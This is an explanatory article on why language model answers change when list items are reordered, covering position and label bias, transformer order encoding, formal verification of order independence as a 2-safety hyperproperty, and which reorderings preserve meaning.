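# Sensitivity of language models to input order, and permutation-invariant designs

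## What does it mean for an answer to depend on input order?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. People often give it texts containing a list whose order has no meaning, such as the answer options of an exam question or passages from a search engine. The model still receives the list as a sequence, and its answer often changes when the same items are reordered, an effect researchers call order sensitivity.

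What counts as a change needs careful definition. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) uses the example of a question asking which city is the capital of France. Suppose someone asks it twice, the second time with the last option moved to the top and the others each moved down one place.

| Letter | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| A | Budapest | Zurich |
| B | Paris | Budapest |
| C | Heidelberg | Paris |
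| D | Zurich | Heidelberg |

A model that answers B and then C has given two letters and one answer, Paris. This is correct behaviour, because the letter only names a place in the list and Paris has moved. A model that answers B both times has given one letter and two answers, Paris and then Budapest. That is a flip. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, count changes this way, by content, so a model that answers A however the options rotate counts as flipping. (A model that picks Zurich in both orders does not flip. It is stable and wrong.)

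In practice, reordering tends to change a model's answer on less clear-cut questions than this one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, moved three of the five options in a commonsense question, and the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 changed from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window". In an example from McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, Meta's Llama 2 answered an exam question correctly in its published order and incorrectly in reverse order. Both models date from 2023. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that the largest recent models are much less sensitive to order than small ones.

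### Invariance and equivariance

The elements of an input are the units that can be reordered, here the four cities. A permutation rearranges the elements without changing their contents. A list of n elements has n! possible orders, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Four elements have 24 orders, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800.

So experimenters usually run a sample. Egressy and Stühmer tested 24 of the 120 orders of their five-option questions. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, run as many orders as there are options, with each option appearing exactly once in each position. A sample can prove that an answer depends on order, but it can't rule this out, because an untested order may change the answer. Proving dependence takes at least two runs, and two are enough. Computer scientists call order independence a 2-safety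 property for this reason, meaning that any violation can be shown with two finite runs.

A computation can treat order properly in two ways. It is permutation-invariant if reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged. For example, the sum of 2, 5 and 11 is 18 in all six orders. A computation is permutation-equivariant if reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Subtracting the average, 6, from each number in (2, 5, 11) gives (−4, −1, 5), and doing the same to (11, 2, 5) gives (5, −4, −1), so each number keeps its own result. A function that adds three times the first number, twice the second and the third has neither property, since it gives 27 for (2, 5, 11) and 42 for (11, 2, 5).

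Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, a paper on neural networks that take sets as input, put the two definitions in symbols. For three elements and any permutation $\pi$, a function $f$ is invariant if

$$f(x_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(2)}, x_{\pi(3)}) = f(x_1, x_2, x_3),$$

and a function $\mathbf{f}$ with one output per element, $f_1$ to $f_3$, is equivariant if

$$\mathbf{f}(x_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(2)}, x_{\pi(3)}) = (f_{\pi(1)}(x), f_{\pi(2)}(x), f_{\pi(3)}(x)).$$

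For the question about France, the city the model picks should be invariant to the order of the options, while its scores for the options should be equivariant. If Paris has probability 0.9 as option B, it should still have probability 0.9 when it is listed as option C.

Definitions of order independence vary in strictness. Liu and colleagues define a strong condition, under which every option keeps exactly the same probability in every order, and a weaker one, under which only the top-scoring option has to stay the same. If Paris gets 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another, the model meets only the weaker condition. They use the weaker condition, which they consider more practical. Li and colleagues require even less, only that a model's average score over a whole dataset stay roughly the same when the elements move. A model can meet that requirement and still change many of its answers, as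 long as it gains about as many correct answers as it loses. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that small models changed 25 to 30% of their answers on the American law-school admission exam after a shuffle, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

### Position, label and item

Flips also differ in their source. One source is position bias, a systematic preference for elements in certain places. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) asked a model from the Qwen family to pick the best of several images, and replaced the letters A to D with two-character codes unrelated to order. The model still picked the image presented first in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread.

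The codes were necessary because letters introduce their own bias. Label bias is a preference for an option's label, regardless of the option's position or content. In an ordinary exam question, it can't be distinguished from position bias, because the second option is always B. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two in 20 models. They measured the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the letters of the correct option. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, it was 5.5 with the usual lettering. When they shuffled the letters, so that B could appear anywhere in the list, it fell only to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0.

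So in that model the unevenness followed the letters, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a primary cause of the skew in the models they tested. Some models still had a pronounced position bias without letters, which varied irregularly with the model and the task. All of these models are from 2023 or earlier. The image experiment above shows that position bias can also be large on its own.

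Some flips don't come from any general preference. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka give the example of a question that asks what most items in retail stores are, even on sale, with both "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. They conjecture that a model is uncertain between its top options on such a question, and that the placement of the options then determines its answer, with the favored position varying by question. Ok and colleagues have since found that flips concentrate on questions where the two leading options are close in probability, though they leave open whether the uncertainty causes the flips.

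This item-specific sensitivity is easy to miss in averages. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, by having it compare pairs of statements in both orders. In two political-science studies, the winner changed for 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs. In one study the model favored the second-listed statement, but in the other it had almost no preference for either position. Chance variation can't explain much of this, because repeating an identical request gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. These repeated runs are a same-order control. Without one, if shuffling changes answers equally in both directions, the cause could be either item-specific sensitivity or randomness.

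### How order gets into a transformer

Nearly all large language models are decoder-only transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; "Budapest" might enter the network as "Buda" and "pest". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

Most of the mixing between tokens happens in a step called attention. For each token, the layer computes how well its vector matches the vectors of the other tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on vectors a, b and c, the result is 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c. The order of the terms doesn't change the sum, so attention alone carries no information about order. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as $\text{Attn}(PX)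 = P\,\text{Attn}(X)$, where $X$ holds the token vectors and $P$ permutes them, which is equivariance again, now over tokens. This would be a serious problem for language, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same vector. Designers therefore add order information in two ways.

One source of order dependence is the causal mask, the rule that each token draws information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the list of cities, the vectors for option A are computed without the other options, while those for option D can draw on all four. Swapping A and D therefore changes both sets of vectors. Egressy and Stühmer note, citing a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues, that the mask alone is enough to reconstruct the order of the input.

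The other is position encoding, a signal for where each token stands. Early transformers added a position-specific vector to each token. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is now a common form. It splits the vectors that attention compares into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $q$ is a vector at position $m$, $k$ one at position $n$, and $R(\phi)$ a rotation by the angle $\phi$, the match between them becomes

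$$(R(m\theta)q)^\top (R(n\theta)k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k,$$

so position enters only through the distance n − m. At ten degrees per position, tokens at positions 3 and 7 end up 40 degrees apart, and so do tokens at 103 and 107. (Real models use many rotation speeds at once.) Moving Paris from B to C changes its distance from the question and from the place where the answer begins, and with them the weights.

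Some of the newest models leave out explicit position encoding in some layers. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has none in the layers where attention spans the whole text. According to the paper, order still affects those layers because other layers mix neighbouring tokens. It is harder to explain why these mechanisms should lead to a preference for one option over another than to explain how order gets in.

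The network's final output is a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the largest. In ordinary use, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens. A 60–40 split at temperature 1 becomes roughly 69–31 at 0.5, and at 0 the program always takes the top token. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a changed answer is hard to attribute to chance. Rounding errors can still affect the output, however. Egressy and Stühmer found that these errors vary with the order of the hardware's arithmetic, and they had to run even a provably order-independent network at higher numerical precision to get identical outputs.

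### Where the order comes from

Answer options are the most studied case, mostly because multiple-choice exams are easy to mark, but prompts can contain at least four other kinds of list.

In-context examples are solved cases placed in the prompt to show the model what to do. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) arranged the same 25 labelled sentiment examples, five for each grade from very negative to very positive, in ascending, descending and random order. Retrieved documents are passages that a search system adds to the prompt so the model can use them to answer the question. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a model that summarizes medical papers for a doctor, and ask whether the doctor can trust it if shuffling the papers changes the summary.

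Developers also use language models as judges to compare or grade the outputs of other models. When a judge compares outputs, the elements are the competing answers. A judge that grades a single answer still reads a list of descriptions of the possible scores, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias over that list too, in different directions for different judges. In listwise reranking, the model gets a list of candidates, such as search results, and returns a new ranking of them. The candidates always arrive in some order, usually from an earlier system that uses less compute.

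In most of these cases, software sets the order and the user never learns what it was. A person who types in a question can notice an odd answer and ask again with the options swapped, but a program usually queries the model once and acts on the result. Liu and colleagues study models used this way, to route documents or choose the next tool for an AI agent. An upstream program orders the options, perhaps differently on each call, and a downstream program uses the result without human review. The damage can build up over a chain of decisions. In web tasks of at least five steps, under the worst tested order, the model that had been most robust in their other tests kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

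Whoever controls the order has some influence over the outcome. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that AI shopping agents tended to over-select the first product shown. Sellers write the product descriptions, but the platform decides which product comes first. An audit can easily miss this influence if it averages results across orders. An agent that always picks the first of two products will buy each one half the time when tested in both orders, the same average as an agent with no preference.

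When the input order depends on earlier choices, a small position bias can grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which many agents recommended songs and, in one condition, the songs were listed by popularity. The paper warns that even a slight preference for early positions could lead all the agents to favour whichever songs happened to be at the top early on. It offers this as a possible explanation for part of its results, but no experiment that controls for position bias has yet settled the question.

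## How is order independence stated as a relation between runs?

Suppose a model reads the question about France with Paris as option B and answers Paris. We can't tell from that run whether the order mattered, because a model that answers Paris in every order would give the same answer, and so would a model that always picks the second option. Order independence is a requirement on how runs relate to each other, and the theory of such requirements comes largely from computer security.

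### Properties of runs and properties of systems

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a run as a trace, the sequence of states that a system passes through. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all of its traces belong to the set. One example is that a program never writes to the network after reading a file. We can check each trace separately, and a single trace outside the set shows that the system lacks the property.

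Some requirements can't be checked one trace at a time. A limit on the mean response time over all runs, for example, allows a slow run as long as enough others are quick. Noninterference, a classic security requirement, demands that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Judging one trace therefore requires knowing what the system does in another, where those commands are missing. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of traces hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each of which represents a permitted system.

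Order independence is noninterference with the order in the role of the secret. The contents of the options are public, and someone who sees only the chosen content should learn nothing about the order. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for the security version, over all pairs of traces, in which equal public inputs imply equal public outputs. Adapted to order, it becomes

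$$\forall t\;\forall t':\quad \mathrm{in}(t')\text{ is a reordering of }\mathrm{in}(t)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{out}(t')=\mathrm{out}(t).$$

In Clarkson and Schneider's account, a safety property forbids a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can undo. For a hyperproperty, the bad thing is a finite set of finite traces, and the hyperproperty is k-safety if k traces are always enough to show a violation. Their example for general k is a system that stores a secret in k shares and outputs one share per run. The system must never output all k shares across its runs, and an observer may need to see k runs to detect that it has.

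Order independence is the case k = 2, since two runs of a deterministic model with different answers are a complete counterexample. It doesn't matter which answer is correct or how the model behaves on other questions, and no later run can repair the failure. (The runs do have to end. Clarkson and Schneider show that a rule against one run stopping while its partner goes on forever isn't a safety requirement, because an observer can never be sure that the second run won't stop too. Language models normally have a cap on output length, so the problem doesn't arise.)

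### The specification

Let $x$ be the list of elements and $\pi x$ the same list after the permutation $\pi$, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Then an invariant $f$ and an equivariant $g$ satisfy

$$f(\pi x)=f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(\pi x)=\pi\,g(x)$$

for all inputs $x$ and all allowed permutations $\pi$. Which permutations to allow depends on the task. An option that reads "none of the above", for example, usually has to stay last.

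The two equations don't quite imply each other. If a model's scores are equivariant and a program picks the top-scoring option, the chosen content is invariant unless there is a tie. If Paris and Zurich both score 0.4 and the program picks whichever is listed first, the answer depends on the order even though the scores don't. To keep the answer invariant, the program has to break ties by content, for instance by picking the alphabetically first option.

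A single run can also refute equivariance for a deterministic model if the list contains a repeated item. Suppose "Paris" appears twice and gets 0.6 in one place and 0.3 in the other. Swapping the two copies leaves the input unchanged, so the model must return the same scores, but equivariance requires the two scores to swap. Both can hold only if the scores are equal, and here they aren't. A single run can't refute invariance, because a model that always gives the same answer is invariant and could have produced that run.

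Sousa and Dillig (2016), in *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties*, express a requirement on k runs of a program as a condition on their inputs and a condition on their outputs. For a relation $R(x,y)$ to be symmetric, a second run with the two inputs swapped must give the same output as the first. The program $z = x - y$ fails this requirement, but it meets one where the second output must be the negative of the first.

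The second test is close to what Java requires of a comparator, a function that decides which of two objects comes first. Swapping the objects must flip the sign of the result. Likewise, when a language model judges a pair of answers, swapping them should change "the first is better" to "the second is better".

Comparators must also be transitive, which is a 3-safety property. Sousa and Dillig describe a poker-hand comparator from a programming forum that breaks transitivity when one hand is a full house and another has three of a kind. A judge can likewise be order-independent on every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

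### From neighbouring swaps to every order

The specification covers n! permutations, but nobody has to prove them one at a time. Swaps of neighbouring elements can produce any order. Reversing ABCD, for example, takes six of them:

ABCD → BACD → BCAD → BCDA → CBDA → CDBA → DCBA

If $f$ gives the same output before and after any neighbouring swap, for all inputs, then its output is the same at every step of this chain, including the first and last. For four elements, this means three conditions (swap places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4) replace 23, one for each order other than the original. For ten elements, nine conditions replace 3,628,799.

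The argument is weaker if each swap of neighbours may change the probability of Paris by up to ε. Getting from one order to another can take up to n(n−1)/2 such swaps, so the total change can reach εn(n−1)/2. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.06 for four elements and 0.45 for ten. This limit can't be improved in general. For example, a score equal to ε times the number of pairs that are out of alphabetical order changes by exactly ε with each neighbouring swap, and by the full εn(n−1)/2 when an alphabetical list is reversed.

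This argument does not reduce the amount of testing needed, because it requires the swap condition to hold from every order, including BCAD and CBDA in the chain above. A tester who takes one exam question and tries the three neighbouring swaps of its printed order has seen four of its 24 orders. Without some knowledge of how the model works, the tester has to run all 24 to show order independence on that question, and the result does not carry over to any other question.

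### Running two copies

Most verification tools check one run at a time, but self-composition adapts them to pairs of runs. The verifier takes two copies of the program, gives them related inputs, and treats the pair as a single program whose two outputs must match. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this approach works in principle for any k-safety property, because a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it.

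The difficulty of the proof depends on how the copies are aligned. Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel (2023), in *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability*, discuss a program that adds up the squares of the whole numbers from a up to, but not including, b. A wider interval should give a larger sum. For the intervals 1 to 5 and 2 to 4, the final sums are 30 and 13. If the copies run in lockstep, the first has the smaller sum after one step (1 against 4) and after two (5 against 13), and overtakes on the third. A proof would have to track the size of the gap, which is itself a sum of squares. If the second copy waits until the first has reached 2, the running sums are 1 and 0, then 5 and 4, then 14 and 13. The first copy always has the larger sum, and a solver can carry that simple fact from step to step.

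Comparing two copies of a network in lockstep works well when the network is built to treat its elements as a set. If the second copy receives the same list in a different order, its vectors are the first copy's vectors reordered, and every equivariant layer preserves this relation. A final sum over the elements then gives the same result in both copies. The proof depends only on how the layers connect, so it holds for any weights, before and after training, up to rounding errors.

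An ordinary network has no such structure, so a verifier has to work with the particular weights that training produced. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) did this for global robustness and global fairness. Global robustness means that no two similar inputs get different labels. For global fairness, the two inputs differ in an attribute such as gender. They joined two copies of a network and passed the pair to Marabou, a solver that either finds inputs that break the requirement or proves that none exist.

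Their requirement has an extra condition. The two labels must agree only if the network's confidence in the first one, its highest output probability, is above a threshold κ:

$$\forall x,x':\;\; \mathrm{cond}(x,x')\wedge \mathrm{conf}(f(x))>\kappa\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{class}(f(x))=\mathrm{class}(f(x')).$$

Without this, no network that uses two labels could be globally robust, because two inputs on either side of the boundary between the labels can be arbitrarily similar.

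Athavale and colleagues tested four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on data about credit, income, law students and criminal defendants. For the credit network, they found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and a proof above 0.75. The other three networks were robust at any threshold above 0.5, and each proof took under a minute. Fairness was harder to establish. When they tested fairness with respect to the defendants' ethnicity, they still found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99, and the proof at 0.999 took almost three hours.

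These networks are tiny compared with language models, which can have billions of weights. Another obstacle is softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Marabou can't handle it, so Athavale and colleagues use an approximation. The error is negligible for two outputs, but for n outputs it can reach about $(n-2)/(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2$, which is 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. They limit the method to five outputs. To allow for this error, a proof for confidence 0.9 with five outputs would have to succeed at 0.57. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the error bound is 0.99, which is too large to be useful. A verifier could instead consider only the four option letters, which would reduce the bound to 0.27.

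Athavale and colleagues didn't check permutation symmetry, but their definition would allow it, since cond can be any condition on the two inputs and "x′ is x with two elements swapped" is a set of linear equations. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists permutation invariance and equivariance as examples of properties one might specify for a network. In *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties*, Mehta and Hsu (2025) built a tool that proves symmetries of conventional programs, and it uncovered an error in a published model of a dynamical system. Published proofs of permutation symmetry for a trained network whose architecture doesn't guarantee it are hard to find, if any exist.

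Order independence doesn't require the confidence condition, as robustness does, because a classifier that adds up its elements can use many labels and still be exactly invariant. The condition might still make a proof possible for ordinary networks, since flips concentrate on questions where two options are close. However, Athavale and colleagues point out that a network with low confidence everywhere passes automatically. The condition also prevents a verifier from chaining swaps to cover every permutation. A confident answer to ABCD guarantees the same answer to BACD, but if the model's confidence on BACD is low, nothing follows for BCAD, so the verifier would have to prove every permutation separately.

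### When the model samples its answers

So far the model has been deterministic. At temperatures above zero, it draws its answer at random, so different answers to two orders don't prove that the model is sensitive to order. Suppose a model answers Paris with probability 0.9 and Budapest with probability 0.1, whatever the order. The model is invariant, but two independent samples differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so a tester who compares one sample from each of two orders will see a "flip" 18% of the time.

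Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022), in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, discuss the same problem in security. A program that adds random noise to its output can violate the simple two-run requirement even though an observer learns nothing about the secret. One remedy is to require only that, for any two runs, a third is possible with the public behaviour of the first and the secret of the second. For order, this would mean that any answer the model gives in one order must be possible in the others. That requirement is far too weak for language models. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every answer is possible in every order, and even a model that picks whichever option comes first 99% of the time would pass.

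The requirement therefore has to be about probabilities. Either the distribution over answers is the same in every order,

$$P(y\mid \pi x)=P(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all answers } y,$$

or the two distributions differ by at most some ε. Clarkson and Schneider state the security version, probabilistic noninterference, as an equality of this kind. They show that it is a safety requirement if the system has finitely many states, but their traces include the transition probabilities. In practice, a tester who can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D off the model is back in the deterministic case, because the output of a run is then the distribution itself and two runs can refute equality. A tester who sees only sampled text needs many runs.

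Even with a fixed random seed, two runs with different input orders can give different answers. A sampler might draw a number u between 0 and 1 and lay the options end to end in listed order. With Paris first, Paris covers 0 to 0.9 and Budapest the rest. With Budapest first, Budapest covers 0 to 0.1 and Paris the rest. The same u then gives different answers whenever it is below 0.1 or above 0.9, which is 20% of the time, slightly more often than with independent draws. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) instead builds an invariant distribution by feeding random noise and an invariant summary of the elements into one function. The same noise then gives the same answer in every order, so a two-run test works again.

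Same-order controls help, but counting disagreements can miss small differences between orders. Let the probability of Paris be p in one order and q in the other, with Budapest as the only alternative. Samples from different orders disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Samples from the same order disagree with probability 2p(1−p) or 2q(1−q), which averages p + q − p² − q². The excess is (p − q)². If reordering lowers the probability of Paris from 0.9 to 0.8, the disagreement rate is 26%, against an average of 25% for the controls, so a shift of ten percentage points adds only one point of disagreement. Estimating p and q separately and comparing them is better.

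### What sampling can establish

Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, work out how many runs such estimates take. Their method treats the system as a black box and returns a number that is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an average of values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size of

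$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 738 runs. Estimating the difference between two probabilities takes more runs, since both estimates contribute error. Ahmadian and Torfah compared how often a program with ten threads ended in a certain output under two secret inputs. They used 8,122 runs for a tolerance of 0.05 and 203,008 for 0.01, and found gaps of 0.118 and 0.111, so the secret influences the output. A tester who replaced the two secrets with two orders of one exam question would need 4,061 runs per order for a tolerance of 0.05.

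Their logic can also express a worst case, such as the largest gap over all pairs of inputs. They estimate it by fitting a curve to the most extreme values in the sample and extrapolating to the end of the tail. This assumes the tail has a certain mathematical form, which estimating an average doesn't require.

For yes-or-no checks, they use a stopping rule in which each passing run counts as a little evidence, and the verifier accepts after enough passes in a row. With a deterministic language model, a tester could draw a random question and a random reordering for each run. After 59 draws without a flip, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a flip is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws without a flip.

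Testing a random sample takes much less work than a proof, but the requirement may still be false when the test passes. Ahmadian and Torfah checked whether the destination address in a hardware controller affects the signal on its data line. An exhaustive model checker had already found an effect, but their statistical tool reported none after 90,000 samples with a tolerance of 0.05, because the runs that reveal it are too rare. The guarantee also depends on how the tester draws the questions and orders. A flip rate below 1% in random tests is little protection against a seller or platform that searches for the one order that favours its product.

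## When should the order of the input matter?

A requirement of order independence has to specify which permutations it covers, because reordering some inputs changes their meaning. Suppose the fourth and last option in the question about France were "none of the above". It would rule out the three cities before it, but in second place it would rule out only one, and in first place it would refer to nothing. A model that changes its answer after such a move may be interpreting the question correctly.

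### Which permutations preserve the meaning?

For *LegalBench.PT*, a test of Portuguese law, Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn real exams into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o tended to make the second option the correct one, so they shuffled the options. They could not shuffle freely in eighteen questions, because some options mentioned others. Where an option named others by letter, as in "both options a) and b) are possible", they kept the original order. Where the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", they left it last and shuffled the rest.

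Keeping the original order is safe but stricter than necessary. If option D is "both A and B", then A and B can trade places, and so can C and D, which leaves four acceptable orders.

Rating scales allow even fewer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to the organisation's polling methods, recommends randomizing many lists of options but generally not scales such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor", because their sequence helps people place their answers. Reversing a scale is acceptable. In one Pew question about abortion, half the sample gets the options from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", and the other half gets them the other way round. (This doesn't stop people from favouring an option for its place in the list, but it spreads the effect over both ends of the scale.)

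| Four elements | Moves that preserve the meaning | Allowed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Four cities | Any | 24 |
| Three cities, then "none of the above" | Any among the cities | 6 |
| Three options, then "both A and B" | A with B, C with D | 4 |
| A four-point rating scale | Reversal | 2 |
| Four purchases, oldest first, without dates | None | 1 |

The allowed permutations in each row form a group, meaning that doing two in succession, or undoing one, gives another allowed permutation. As with free reordering, a proof only has to cover permutations that generate the whole group. Two swaps of neighbouring cities are enough for "none of the above", and the reversal is enough for the rating scale, where no neighbouring swap is allowed.

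The question can also refer to positions. If a model sees a red car and then a blue one, and must name the colour of the car in the first image, swapping the images changes the right answer from red to blue. For Facet-Probe, their audit of order sensitivity in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) excluded 52 of the 70 questions from Mantis-Eval, a multi-image benchmark, and 5 of the 200 from MedFrameQA, a medical one, because the question or its options referred to an image's position.

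A naive audit would count every correct change of answer on these questions as a flip, so a perfect model could have a flip rate of up to 74% on Mantis-Eval and 2.5% on MedFrameQA. A model that kept answering "red" would look stable, and the audit could rank a worse model above a better one. Paruchuri and colleagues sorted 49 flips from Mantis-Eval by apparent cause before applying the screen, and now treat that result as exploratory.

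In a conversation, later messages can cancel earlier ones. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, an instruction no longer applies if a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it. A user who writes "answer in French" and later "answer in English" should get English, and swapping the two messages should produce French. If the conflicting instructions come from different levels, the higher level prevails regardless of order, so an instruction from an app's developer overrides one from its user. The order of compatible requests, such as "use metric units" and "keep it short", normally shouldn't matter.

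Many prompts have both ordered and unordered parts. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) studied recommenders that read a user's past interactions and then rank 25 candidate items. The paper keeps the history in time order and treats the candidates as a set, except when a system's designers intend the candidate order to be an input. The candidates have 25! possible orders, about 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the desired ranking is the same for all of them.

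### Sets and sequences in one prompt

Egressy and Stühmer write such an input as a sequence of sets, each containing one or more pieces of text. The sets have a fixed order, but the pieces inside a set don't. Ordinary text is a set with one member. With square brackets for the sequence and braces for the sets, the prompt for a film recommender might be:

```
[ {"The user watched, oldest first: Alien, Heat, Fargo."},
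  {"Here are the candidates."},
  {"Jaws", "Up", "Big"},
  {"Rank them, best first."} ]
```

The specification requires the same ranking for all six orders of the three candidates. If the input contains several unordered sets, their numbers of orders multiply, so adding a set of four reviews would give 6 × 24 = 144 orders.

The notation can handle "none of the above" by putting that option in its own set after the others. It can't express a rating scale, which can be reversed but not otherwise reordered, because a sequence rules out reversal and a set of four options allows all 24 orders. If elements repeat, the notation needs multisets, which count repeats, because a set would collapse three identical examples into one.

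Numbering the elements of a set puts their order back into the input. Suppose the candidates are "1. Jaws", "2. Up" and "3. Big". Moving Big to the top and renumbering gives "1. Big", "2. Jaws" and "3. Up". The text of every element has changed, so even a network that ignores the order of a set may rank the films differently. Egressy and Stühmer therefore removed the option numbers from SIQA, a dataset of questions about social situations.

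Alternatively, each film could keep its number, so that Big is number 3 wherever it appears in the list. Reordering then leaves the set of numbered films unchanged, but the numbers are still arbitrary, and a model with a label bias may favour whichever film is number 1. To rule that out, the specification has to cover renumbering as well as reordering.

### When rank is evidence

A number attached to an input element, such as a search rank, is useful if it is informative. Suppose a search engine returns five documents, exactly one of which is relevant. It ranks the relevant one first 60% of the time, and in each of the other four places 10% of the time. If the texts give no clue about which document is relevant, a reader who picks the top-ranked one is right 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a reader who ignores rank.

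Now suppose the texts rule out every document except the first and the fourth, and that on wording alone the fourth is twice as likely to be the relevant one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the rank by the odds from the text:

$$\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{fourth})}=\frac{0.6}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{2}=3.$$

The first document is therefore relevant with probability 75%. A reader who ignored the rank would have chosen the fourth, with 67% confidence. If the wording had favoured the fourth by 20 to 1, it would have won despite its rank. (The calculation assumes that rank and wording are independent evidence. In practice they overlap, because search engines also rank by the text.)

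A permutation-invariant model that receives only the texts can't use the rank at all. The remedy is to write the rank into each document, for instance by starting the first one with "search rank 1". This loses nothing, because anyone can recover the original list by sorting the documents by their written ranks. In symbols, for every function $f$ of the ordered list there is an invariant function $g$ with

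$$f(d_1,\dots,d_n)=g(\{(d_1,1),\dots,(d_n,n)\}).$$

If the prompt states each document's rank, the program can list the documents in any order, and any effect that the order still has is an error. Stating each document's score is better still, because it also shows whether the top document scored only slightly higher than the next. Similarly, if every purchase in a user's history is dated, the purchases can appear in any order.

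*InsertRank* (Seetharaman, Dhole and Bansal, 2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reranks documents better when their BM25 scores are written in the prompt. BM25 is a standard measure of how well a document's words match a query. The tests used two benchmarks, BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning, and R2MED, which is medical. The table gives the average quality of the new rankings, where 1 is the maximum.

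| Documents in the prompt | BRIGHT | R2MED |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked, without scores | 0.334 | 0.480 |
| Shuffled, without scores | 0.285 | 0.488 |
| Shuffled, with scores | 0.322 | 0.445 |
| Ranked, with scores | 0.345 | 0.484 |

On BRIGHT, shuffling lowered performance by 0.049, and adding written scores recovered about three quarters of that. Order still mattered, since the ranked prompt with scores did better than the shuffled one with scores by 0.023, although both contain the same information. On R2MED, shuffling alone did no harm, and adding scores to the shuffled list made the result worse. Writing the evidence into the documents therefore makes it available in every order, but the model may still use it badly.

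### Exchangeable examples

Whether the order of in-context examples should matter depends on how the examples were generated. A random sequence is exchangeable if every order of the same outcomes is equally likely. Flips of one coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable. Three heads and a tail have the same probability in all four possible orders, so only the counts matter for predicting the next flip. If every bias was equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next flip is heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3, regardless of when the tail came.

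Order matters when examples come from a changing process. Take a machine that starts with heads or tails at random, then repeats its last output 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time. The sequence HHTT has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405, while HTHT has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005. The next output is heads with probability 10% after HHTT and 90% after TTHH, although both sequences contain two heads and two tails. Shuffling the record before making a prediction would hide which output came last, which is the most useful information in it.

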